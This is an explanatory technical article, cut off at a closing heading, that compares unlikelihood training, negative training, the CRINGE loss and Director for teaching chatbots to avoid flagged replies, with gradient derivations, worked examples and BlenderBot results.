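# Training language models away from flagged outputs: unlikelihood, the CRINGE loss and Director

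## What does it mean to train a model on what it should not say?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and a chatbot built on one writes its replies by choosing likely continuations of the conversation so far. Developers train such models mainly by imitation, adjusting them to give higher probability to text that people wrote. Once the chatbot is in use, users and paid testers flag some of its replies as rude, false, off topic or contradictory. A flagged reply can then serve as a negative example, which is text the model should become less likely to produce.

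Researchers at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) and several universities developed three methods for training on negative examples. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to reduce repetitive text. Within months, *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied it to collected examples of bad dialogue. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) instead gave the model a second output layer that scores each candidate word, and *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a penalty that trains the model to rank flagged words below its own alternatives.

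### Why imitation cannot use a bad reply

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit s_i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "dog", "cat" and "sofa", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so no token can lose probability without others gaining it.

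Likelihood training, the standard method, goes through example text and computes a loss of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token in the toy case is "cat", the loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.4. To reduce it, the training step raises the logit of "cat" in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and lowers the logits of "dog" and "sofa" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.09. "Dog" and "sofa" lose probability only because "cat" was the correct token.

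Training on a flagged reply with the standard objective makes every token in it more likely, when the aim is to make the reply less likely. Arora and colleagues note that this objective cannot use labels that mark errors, even when the data includes them. A developer can only leave the reply out.

Leaving unwanted text out of the training data does little about habits that the model already has. Chatbots of this period learned conversation largely from internet forums, where, as Adolphs and colleagues observe, people commonly answer a toxic message with another, and the models picked up the pattern. Models can also develop faults when the training text is fine. Welleck and colleagues trained a model on ordinary human writing and had it continue passages by always taking the most probable token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5%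 in the human text. They blame the likelihood objective, which rewards the model for giving high probability to the next token of a human text but doesn't evaluate the text that the model generates on its own.

### Where flags come from

The easiest way to collect flagged outputs is to give users a button. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons beside each message. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Most people ignored the icons. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed some 2.8 million of the bot's messages and found a thumbs-down on about 2.2% of them and the reason "inappropriate" on only 0.1%.

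Paid annotators cost more, but they skip fewer replies. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge every chatbot reply in FITS, a dataset of conversations about everyday tasks such as finding recipes. When a reply was unsatisfactory, the worker wrote what was wrong with it, and then supplied a better search query, pointed to the relevant search result or wrote a better reply.

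Either kind of human judgement can train a classifier, often called a reward model, to flag text by itself. The classifier can label the roughly 95% of messages that nobody rated, and can label new replies as fast as the chatbot generates them. Its accuracy depends on the judgements used to train it. In the BlenderBot 3 data, a classifier trained on 94,428 user reactions reached 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker annotations reached 88.8%. Both figures come from test messages on which three annotators agreed, so they exclude contentious cases.

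Whatever its source, a flag usually covers a whole reply. Suppose someone asks for a small dog breed and the chatbot answers, "Happy to help! A good small breed is the Saint Bernard." Only "Saint Bernard" is wrong, but the flag covers every word, so a method that works token by token will also treat "Happy to help" as something the model should not have said. Li and colleagues penalise every token of contradictory replies in this way. Arora and colleagues allow for labels on individual tokens where someone has provided them, but a thumbs-down button doesn't collect such labels.

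### Where the three methods act

Unlikelihood training and the CRINGE loss both change the training loss. The model still trains on good text with the usual likelihood loss, but flagged text gets a separate penalty. Unlikelihood training penalizes the model for giving a flagged token a high probability, while CRINGE penalizes it for giving the token a high logit relative to a plausible alternative. A tunable weight balances the penalty against the likelihood loss. Neither method changes the model's structure or how it generates text after training.

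Director changes both the model's architecture and how it generates text. Its language-model head, the ordinary output layer, learns from good text as usual. A second head, the classifier, learns from flagged and approved text to classify each possible next token as wanted or unwanted. During generation, the model multiplies the probabilities from the two heads, so a token must score well on both to be likely. An operator can strengthen or weaken the classifier's influence without retraining, which the loss-based methods do not allow. But Adolphs and colleagues point out that Director is harder to add to an existing model, because it requires an extra layer and changes to the generation code.

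There are simpler alternatives to all three methods. A developer can drop the bad replies and train only on the good ones. Another option is reranking, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged, generates several replies and uses a separate classifier to pick the best. This helps only if at least one of the replies is acceptable. If a person has written a corrected reply, the model can learn to imitate it through ordinary likelihood training.

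Dropping bad replies and training only on the good ones is a serious alternative to training against the bad ones. In a comparison on the BlenderBot 3 data, Xu, Ju and colleagues started from a model whose replies a reward model rated good 83.3% of the time. Training on approved replies alone raised that to 90.3%. Adding the flagged replies through the CRINGE loss raised it only to 90.4%, but increased word overlap with expert-written answers from 16.6 to 17.5, so how much the negative examples helped depends almost entirely on the measure used.

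### The BlenderBot chatbots

Most of the experiments used the BlenderBot family of chatbots. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original BlenderBot, which was trained on Reddit discussions and then on conversations that crowdworkers had written to display personality, knowledge and empathy. Later versions added internet search and a memory of earlier chats. SeeKeR, a closely related model, first writes out relevant knowledge from its search results and then uses it to write a reply. Model size is given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

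| Model | Year | Parameters | Part in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 2020 | 90 million to 9.4 billion | A 400-million version was the base for tests on toxic and contradictory replies |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2021 | 2.7 billion | Base model for FITS |
| SeeKeR | 2022 | about 3 billion | Second base model for FITS |
| BlenderBot 3 | 2022 | 3, 30 and 175 billion | Public deployment that collected users' flags |
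| BlenderBot 3x | 2023 | 3 billion in the method comparisons | Retrained on those flags with the CRINGE loss |

The evidence that directly compares the three methods therefore comes mostly from models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the assistants in use in 2026.

### Four measures and their weak points

**F1 overlap** compares the words of a generated reply with those of a human reply at the same point in the conversation. Precision is the share of generated words that appear in the human reply, recall is the share of human words that appear in the generated reply, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the human wrote "i love hiking with my dog" and the model wrote "i love my cat", precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 0.6. Papers often report F1 multiplied by 100.

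A good reply may share no words with the reference. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) point out that "Oh sure!" and "Nah" are both sensible answers to a suggestion to go to the cinema. They tested several word-overlap scores related to F1 and found weak correlation with human judgement on Twitter conversations and none on technical support chats. F1 can also reward a nonsensical reply. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored an F1 of 19.6, higher than any entrant in the 2018 chatbot competition. The Director and CRINGE papers use F1 on the same dataset to check that their models can still hold an ordinary conversation, and every model in their main test results scores below 19. Adolphs and colleagues use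 F1 to rule out that replies have become generic, but a steady F1 is poor evidence of this, although a sharp fall would be a warning sign.

**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten therefore has a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity is calculated on text written by people, it does not measure what the model itself would write. Roller and colleagues found that two models with the same perplexity could give vastly different results when they used different procedures to choose their words.

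Perplexity also hides errors because it is an average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. It proved that if a model of a common type copies some ever-longer string correctly and with certainty, there are other strings that it fails to copy even though its average surprise on them shrinks towards zero. Similarly, a training method could spoil a few rare words and leave perplexity almost unchanged. Some researchers instead measure the perplexity of the generated text with a separate model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found this unreliable too, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. The FITS paper gives no perplexity for Director, so the measure cannot be used to rank all three methods there.

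**Classifier accuracy** here means the share of a model's replies that a trained classifier judges acceptable, for instance safe or free of contradiction. It is easy to compute and directly related to the purpose of the training, but a model can learn to produce replies that the classifier accepts and the people whose judgments it imitates would not. The CRINGE safety experiment ran this risk because the same classifier labelled the model's replies for a second round of training and graded the result. Adolphs and colleagues reran the test with Perspective, a separate toxicity-scoring service, and CRINGE still did well. Classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar data. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four standard test sets and 51 on messages from the public website. That comparison somewhat understates its accuracy, because any unsafe bot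 message in the website data was one the same classifier had already missed.

**Human rating** is the measure closest to what developers care about, but it depends on the set-up. Roller and colleagues list the instructions, the length of the conversation and the choice of human partner among the things that affect it. Shuster and colleagues report that in short chats about general topics, crowdworkers rated BlenderBot 1 above BlenderBot 2, at 4.32 against 4.11. In other conversations, which asked for help with specific tasks that required internet search, both models scored lower and BlenderBot 2 came out ahead, at 3.09 against 2.63.

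### Fluency, over-suppression and wrong flags

One practical worry about any method that trains against flagged text is that it may make the model less fluent. Lowering the probability of a flagged token raises the probability of other tokens, and the flag doesn't indicate which ones should gain. If the gain goes to tokens that don't fit the sentence, the model produces a garbled reply instead of an offensive one. The CRINGE loss relies on the model to propose the replacement. *The CRINGE Loss: Learning What Language Not to Model* acknowledges that this assumes the model is good enough to have reasonable candidates.

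Over-suppression is the loss of acceptable or needed outputs along with the flagged ones. The replies can remain fluent, which makes the loss easy to miss. Xu, Ju and colleagues produced an example using a different method, when they trained a model to meet unsafe messages with one fixed, polite change of subject. Its replies were safe 99.4% of the time even in the most hostile conversations. But the share of its replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%, a drop that the safety score alone would not reveal. The researchers also warn that a model trained this way can overuse the canned reply where nothing unsafe has come up.

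The flags themselves can also be wrong. When three crowdworkers reviewed samples of the messages that BlenderBot 3's users had disliked, a majority judged 38% of the "off topic" ones to be good replies, along with 46% of the "inappropriate" and 53% of the "nonsensical". Weighted by how often users chose each reason, about half of all thumbs-downs were on replies that the reviewers thought were good. In an earlier check by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of dislikes, but an objection from any one of the three reviewers counted as agreement. The reviewers may be mistaken, since the user knew what they had wanted from the conversation. But some users flag good replies on purpose, and the CRINGE experiments rested on the assumption that nobody did.

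## How does unlikelihood training lower the probability of a flagged token?

If the model gives a flagged token probability p, the penalty in unlikelihood training is

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

Since 1 − p is the chance that the model picks some other token, this is the likelihood loss applied to the event "anything but this token". The penalty is 0 when p is 0, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Weighted by α, it joins the likelihood loss:

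total loss = likelihood loss on good tokens + α × unlikelihood loss on flagged tokens

### From the loss to the logits

The gradient on each logit shows which tokens lose and which gain. Deriving it takes the chain rule and the softmax formula. The loss rises with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Raising the flagged token's own logit raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), while raising the logit of another token i, with probability p_i, lowers p at a rate of p × p_i. Multiplying these rates gives

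gradient on the flagged token's logit = p

gradient on the logit of any other token i = −p × p_i / (1 − p)

Suppose the flagged token has probability 0.60 and three other tokens have 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The gradients of the unlikelihood loss with respect to their logits are 0.60, −0.375, −0.15 and −0.075. A training step moves each logit against its gradient, so the flagged token's logit falls and the other three rise by the same total amount.

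The penalty is stronger when the flagged token is more likely. At p = 0.60 the gradient on the token's logit is 0.60, and at p = 0.04 it is only 0.04. The penalty therefore weakens as the token's probability falls, and it has little effect on tokens that the model would rarely have written.

The other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities. If a step of size 1 acts directly on the logits in the example, the probabilities become about 0.38, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.06. The flagged token loses 0.22, and 0.17 of that goes to the token that was second most likely. That token was five times as likely as the last one and is now nearly seven times as likely. Lowering the flagged logit alone would have kept the ratio at five to one. The increase doesn't depend on whether the token is a good word, so if the flagged token and the next most likely token are both insults, most of the probability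 that the first loses goes to the second.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scores for its own outputs. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a step that lowers one token's probability raises each alternative's logit in proportion to that alternative's probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "rich-get-richer" and also uses Ren and Sutherland's name for it, the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a softmax classifier without a language model, and finds it extreme when training pushes down a class that already has a low probability. Unlikelihood training largely avoids that extreme case because it pushes only weakly on improbable tokens.

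In a real model, the logits can't change independently because they are computed from parameters shared across all contexts. An update made for one conversation can therefore also change predictions in others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this effect.

### Why not simply minimise log p?

A more obvious penalty is the likelihood loss with its sign reversed. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) used this penalty shortly before unlikelihood training appeared. The method finds bad replies that a trained model is prone to give, then alternates between steps that reduce the log-probability of those replies and ordinary likelihood steps on good text.

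Negative training minimises log p, which puts a gradient of 1 − p on the flagged token's logit and −p_i on every other logit. In the four-token example, the flagged token's gradient is 0.40, smaller than unlikelihood's 0.60. For a flagged token with probability 0.04, it is 0.96, compared with 0.04 for unlikelihood. The unlikelihood gradient is the negative-training gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 0.5. A third option is to minimise p itself, which gives the flagged token's logit a gradient of p(1 − p), as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives.

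| Quantity minimised | Push at p = 0.04 | Push at p = 0.60 | Push at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − p), unlikelihood | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| log p, negative training | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| p itself | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Negative training pushes a token's probability down harder the rarer the token gets, and log p has no lower limit, so the method needs something to restrain it. He and Glass used the likelihood steps and a rule for when to stop. In their experiment on malicious replies, they wrote 500 hostile sentences and searched for inputs that would make the model give them high probability. A sentence counted as a "hit" if its probability passed a threshold based on how the model scored ordinary replies, and training against it continued only while it was a hit. On a dataset of film subtitles, the share of listed sentences that the search could trigger fell from 40.7% to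 5.8%. On 500 similar sentences not used in training, it fell from 36.6% to 12.2%. Perplexity rose from 70.8 to 77.9.

Penalising hostile sentences also made common words in them, such as "you" and "are", less likely in normal text, so He and Glass had to exempt seven frequent tokens from the penalty. In "i hate you", the penalty then applied only to "hate". In a second experiment, they penalised replies that the model overused, like "i don't know", and it began to produce long, ungrammatical ones. They attributed this to the penalty on the end-of-sentence marker, which appears in every negative example, and cut that penalty to a tenth. *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2022) likewise criticises negative training for introducing rare but meaningless replies.

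Not all of this is due to log p. He and Glass didn't test unlikelihood, which would also penalise an end marker that occurs in every flagged reply. Unlikelihood has the opposite weakness to log p, because it pushes hardest on tokens that the model is sure of, as the last column of the table shows. In the Saint Bernard reply, which began "Happy to help", a competent model is nearly certain of "to" after "Happy", so that harmless word gets one of the strongest pushes in the sentence.

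Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, raise this objection about mathematical reasoning, where punctuation and other routine tokens have high probability. They also warn of exploding losses and gradients. The loss does explode as p nears 1, but the gradient on a single flagged logit has size p, so it can't exceed 1 before the weight α is applied. The more serious problem is that the training penalises the wrong tokens. Their remedy penalises a token only if instructing the model to reason badly, for instance as a "careless reasoner", makes that token more likely. It also replaces the loss with 1/(2 − p), whose gradient on the logit is largest at p = 2/3 and almost vanishes near p = 1.

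The same property is useful when high-probability tokens are the problem. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the unlikelihood loss to 50,000 wrong solutions to which a model assigned high probability. They kept α small because large values destabilised training, and hoped the penalty would keep the model's answers varied for later reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the penalty did not improve accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 26.2% of problems at the first attempt after training on hard, correct solutions alone, and 25.6% with the penalty added. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 38.8% without the penalty and 37.0% with it.

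### Repetition, the first target

Welleck and colleagues designed the loss to reduce repetition, which a program can detect without human flags. The token-level version trains on ordinary human text. At each position, the likelihood loss raises the probability of the true next token, while the unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the true next token. The sequence-level version trains on the model's own writing. The model is given 50 tokens of an article and generates 100 more, and the loss penalizes each generated token that is part of a repeated sequence. Generating text during training is slow, so they used this version only in a final 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary updates.

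The experiments used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and measured what share of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one.

| Training | Duplicates, greedy search | Duplicates, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
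| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | n/a |

The sequence-level version had a larger effect without raising perplexity. It penalises mistakes the model makes, whereas the token-level version penalises tokens that appeared earlier in a human-written article. With greedy search, the number of different words in the continuations also rose from 10,800 under likelihood training to 15,400 with both penalties, compared with 19,800 for human writers.

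Crowdworkers saw pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons. The token-level version alone won 17 of 30, which is not statistically significant. The researchers also compared the full method with two methods that need no retraining: nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, and beam blocking, which forbids repeated sequences. Crowdworkers preferred unlikelihood only slightly, at 59% and 60%, and neither result was significant. A small group of language researchers preferred it more clearly, by 30 to 6 and 25 to 9, so the evidence that unlikelihood beats simple blocking comes from a few dozen judgements by specialists.

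The loss also worked on an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), where sequence-level training cut duplicates from 50.6% to 4.2%. Perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49, though ordinary training on the same articles lowered it further, to 15.82. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, repeated the test on GPT-2 five times for each setting. Duplicates averaged 2.4% for the medium-sized model and 5.6% for the small one, where they varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. In their tests unlikelihood did not harm perplexity, which was 13.3 on the medium model against 13.8 for likelihood training.

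In a control experiment in the original paper, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens that the model generated, instead of repeats. Duplicates under greedy search still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when the penalty was on actual repeats. Part of the benefit therefore came from lowering the probability of tokens the model was likely to generate, whether or not they were repeats. When they penalised a random 90%, duplicates did not fall at all and the vocabulary of the continuations halved.

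### From repetition to contradiction

Li and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to dialogue. They started from a model trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit and addressed four faults: copying from the conversation, repetition within a reply, overuse of common words, and contradiction. A program can detect the first three, so for those the model generated replies during training and the loss penalized the offending tokens.

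Repetition was worst in long answers to questions, where unlikelihood training cut the share of duplicate sequences from 61.7% to 5.5%. F1 overlap with human answers rose from 13.0 to 18.3, and perplexity barely changed. People comparing the answers chose the new ones significantly more often. Copying was worst in a task where the chatbot can draw on a passage from Wikipedia. Penalising copying cut the copied share of a reply from 44.1% to 22.9%, compared with 16.0% for human speakers, but it also moved some probability to repetition, which rose within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both at once reduced repetition to 0.9%, but copying then fell only to 31.3%.

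For word frequency, the researchers scaled each token's penalty by how much more often the model used it than people did. They divided the vocabulary into four groups and tried values of α from 1 to 1,000.

| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | n/a |
| Likelihood only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
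| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

With α at 1,000, the highest setting, the share of frequent words almost exactly matched the human share. Most of the share they lost went to the medium group, which rose above the human level, and very little went to the rarest words, which were the most underused. We would expect this from the gradient, although totals over many sentences are only indirect evidence of what happens at one position. People who compared whole conversations significantly preferred the models with α at 10 and 100 to the likelihood model. They had no significant preference between the likelihood model and the model at 1,000, whose use of frequent words was closest to that of humans.

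Contradiction was the only one of the four that needed human judgement. The labels came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset in which crowdworkers had labelled each sentence with the fact it states about its speaker, such as that the speaker likes running. Comparing these facts shows whether two sentences agree, conflict or are unrelated. The researchers used about 110,000 conflicting pairs as negative examples and trained on the remaining pairs with the likelihood loss.

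The test compared the probabilities the model assigned to two possible continuations of a sentence, one acceptable and one contradictory. After ordinary training, when the acceptable continuation was merely unrelated to the first sentence, the model rated it as more probable than the contradiction only 18% of the time. Contradictions tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict, which makes them easy to predict. As continuations of "I do not like running though", "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 under the original model and "I despise running" had 29.9. Unlikelihood training changed these to 226.9 and 9.4.

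| Acceptable continuation | Likelihood only | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first sentence, taken from the same conversation | 72% | 96% |
| Follows from it, taken from elsewhere | 41% | 85% |
| Unrelated to it | 18% | 78% |

The average perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.004. At that probability, the unlikelihood push is almost zero, whereas minimising log p would still push with nearly full force. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. Some consistent sentences also became less likely, with perplexity rising from 17.5 to 26.6 for those that followed from the first sentence but came from elsewhere.

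With a full conversation as context, the gains were smaller but still large. The model chose correctly 89.0% of the time, up from 66.5%, when the acceptable reply followed from an earlier statement, and 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%, when it was unrelated. All of these tests scored sentences that the researchers supplied. People judged the models for repetition and word frequency but not for contradiction, so the results show that the model learned to rate contradictions as improbable, but not how much less often it contradicts itself in conversation.

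### Does the loss promote other unwanted tokens?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that unlikelihood training has two defects. It raises the probability of irrelevant tokens (those neither correct nor flagged), and when several tokens are flagged at one position, it can raise the probability of some of them.

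Both claims follow from the gradient of the unlikelihood term. In the four-token example, every unflagged token rises, including the one at 0.05, regardless of which word it is. If the 0.05 token is flagged as well as the 0.60 token, its own penalty pushes its logit down by 0.05, but the penalty on the 0.60 token pushes it up by 0.075. The logit therefore rises by 0.025 even though the token is flagged.

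Adding the likelihood loss changes the answer. In token-level training on human text, each position also has a correct token, and the likelihood loss pushes every other token down by its own probability. With α = 1, that turns the doubly flagged 0.05 token's rise of 0.025 into a fall of 0.025. It would still rise only if another flagged token had a probability above two-thirds. Irrelevant tokens get some protection too. Welleck and colleagues' own analysis of the combined loss gives the gradient on such a token as

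p_i × (1 − α × p / (1 − p))

which is positive, so that the token's logit falls, as long as p is below 1/(1 + α). For α = 1 the threshold is 0.5. The objection therefore holds for token-level training when the model strongly expects the flagged token, and fails when it doesn't.

A flagged chatbot reply is a harder case because it has no correct token at any position. Li and colleagues penalise one token per position, so flagged tokens can't raise one another's probability. But the likelihood loss acts only on other, good text, so nothing at that position keeps the probabilities of irrelevant tokens down, and they all rise. The sequence-level penalty on repetition has the same problem.

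Jiang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. When they trained GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty at a learning rate of 0.00001, it produced disconnected words and repetitions like "blind blind blind blind", so they had to cut the learning rate tenfold. Their own loss compares each flagged token's logit with the correct token's and leaves all other tokens alone. With greedy search, this loss reduced duplicate four-word sequences to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the two unlikelihood versions combined and 50.9% for likelihood training. Since they also flagged only the preceding 60 tokens instead of the whole passage, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss.

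The improvement was more limited than it appears from those figures. On short passages, their model had a perplexity of 64.0, against 27.4 for unlikelihood. After they excluded heavily repetitive passages, human judges preferred their model's writing by 48% to 43%, but the difference was not significant. Their loss also requires a correct token at the same position as the flagged one, which a user who only presses thumbs-down does not supply.

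## How does the CRINGE loss use the model's own alternatives?

Flagged tokens come without a correct token to replace them, so Adolphs and colleagues compare each one with another token that the model rates as likely at the same position. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". The method is contrastive because it compares two tokens, and iterative because developers can repeat the training on the model's own replies.

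For each token in a flagged reply, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and the part of the flagged reply before that token, and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The training code finds the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the flagged token. In the experiments k was 5.
3. It samples one of the k tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
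4. It sets up a choice between the sampled token and the flagged token, treats the sampled one as correct, and computes the ordinary likelihood loss for that choice.

If s_flagged and s_sampled are the two logits, the loss is

CRINGE loss = −log [exp(s_sampled) / (exp(s_sampled) + exp(s_flagged))] = log(1 + exp(s_flagged − s_sampled))

When the two logits are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It approaches zero as the flagged logit falls far below the other. When the flagged logit is far above the other, the loss is roughly the gap between them. Adolphs and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 for the penalty's weight, α, on the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot and used 0.5 on BlenderBot 2.

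### The unlikelihood loss on two tokens

Softmax divides every exp(s) by the same sum, so exp(s_flagged − s_sampled) is simply p_flagged / p_sampled. Now suppose the vocabulary contained only these two tokens, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. The flagged token's share is

q = p_flagged / (p_flagged + p_sampled)

and the unlikelihood loss on it is

−log(1 − q) = −log [p_sampled / (p_flagged + p_sampled)] = log(1 + p_flagged / p_sampled)

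which is the CRINGE loss. The unlikelihood gradients therefore carry over, with q in place of p and 1 − q as the probability of the only other token:

gradient on the flagged token's logit = q

gradient on the sampled token's logit = −q × (1 − q) / (1 − q) = −q

gradient on every other logit = 0

In the earlier example, the flagged token has probability 0.60 and the others have 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If the code samples the 0.25 token, the push is q = 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71, compared with 0.60 under unlikelihood. A step of size 1 acting directly on the logits changes the four probabilities to about 0.31, 0.53, 0.10 and 0.05. The last two barely change because their logits stay fixed, whereas unlikelihood raised the logits of all three alternatives.

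The difference from unlikelihood is smaller over many updates, because the code samples different alternatives. In the example, it picks the 0.25 token 62.5% of the time, the 0.10 token 25% of the time and the 0.05 token 12.5% of the time. On average, their logits get upward pushes of 0.44, 0.21 and 0.12, or 57%, 28% and 15% of the total, compared with 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% under unlikelihood. CRINGE still pushes likelier tokens up more, though the skew is slightly weaker. In a real vocabulary, the main difference is the cut-off at k, since unlikelihood raises tens of thousands of logits a little, while CRINGE leaves those outside the top five unchanged.

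There is some evidence that comparing two tokens works better than treating them separately. Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with noise-contrastive estimation, which raises the correct token's logit and lowers the flagged tokens' logits in separate terms. With greedy search, 31.8% of the four-word sequences this model generated were duplicates, compared with 0.8% for the model trained with their own loss, which compares the logits directly. But the penalties also differed in strength, because the noise-contrastive loss averages over the flagged tokens while theirs sums over them.

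One baseline in the CRINGE paper, though, suggests that a sampled alternative isn't essential for suppressing toxic replies. It replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each token, and its penalty on a flagged token is log(1 + exp(s_flagged)). This is the CRINGE formula with s_sampled fixed at zero, so it involves no alternative token. In the safety test, 94.7% of the baseline's replies were judged safe, against 94.5% for one round of CRINGE. However, the baseline differs from CRINGE in other ways, such as also pushing down tokens that nobody has labelled.

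### How hard the loss pushes on unlikely tokens

The unlikelihood push depends on the flagged token's probability, while the CRINGE push depends on how that probability compares with the sampled token's.

| Flagged token | Sampled token | Unlikelihood push | CRINGE push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

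The two losses differ most in the third row, where many tokens are about equally likely and CRINGE pushes ten times as hard. In the fourth row, the flagged token is just as improbable, but another token is much more likely, and both losses have little effect.

A developer may want a strong push at a flat position. After "A good small breed is the", a model might spread its probability over dozens of breeds and give "Saint" only 0.04. Unlikelihood would push this token down only slightly, although it begins the one wrong answer in the reply. CRINGE would push it down with a force of 0.40 if it sampled an alternative at 0.06.

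But flat positions are also where many continuations are acceptable. The same flagged reply opened with "Happy to help!", which is one of many ways to begin a helpful reply. If "Happy" had probability 0.04 and the code sampled "Sure" at 0.06, the loss would push "Happy" down just as hard as "Saint", only because it appeared in a flagged reply. Some of these pushes cancel out, because other flagged replies will begin with "Sure" and the code will sometimes sample "Happy" as the alternative. The likelihood loss also raises "Happy" whenever a good reply begins with it. But if a harmless word is more common in flagged replies than in good ones, training will suppress it on balance.

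The CRINGE loss's push also fades slowly as the flagged token becomes less likely. If the alternative has a probability of 0.06, the push stays above 0.05 until the flagged token's probability falls to about 0.003. With unlikelihood, the push drops below 0.05 as soon as the flagged token's probability does.

Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) argue that common unlearning losses specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. Like the CRINGE loss, their method, MASC, compares each token of the unwanted text with the model's own alternatives, in this case the top k taken together. It pushes the token's probability down with constant strength while the token's share of this group is too high. Once the share is safely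 below a threshold, the gradient is exactly zero, and training ends when few enough tokens remain above the threshold.

On a benchmark of invented biographies, MASC finished in 88 seconds, while six other methods took between 305 and 983. It also scored highest on the material that the model was supposed to keep. But on news articles, its score for retained knowledge fell from 54.9 to 23.1, while the four competing methods that didn't destroy this knowledge altogether scored between 34 and 44. Using a cut-off to limit how long training pushes on each token therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model stays intact.

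### When the alternative is no better

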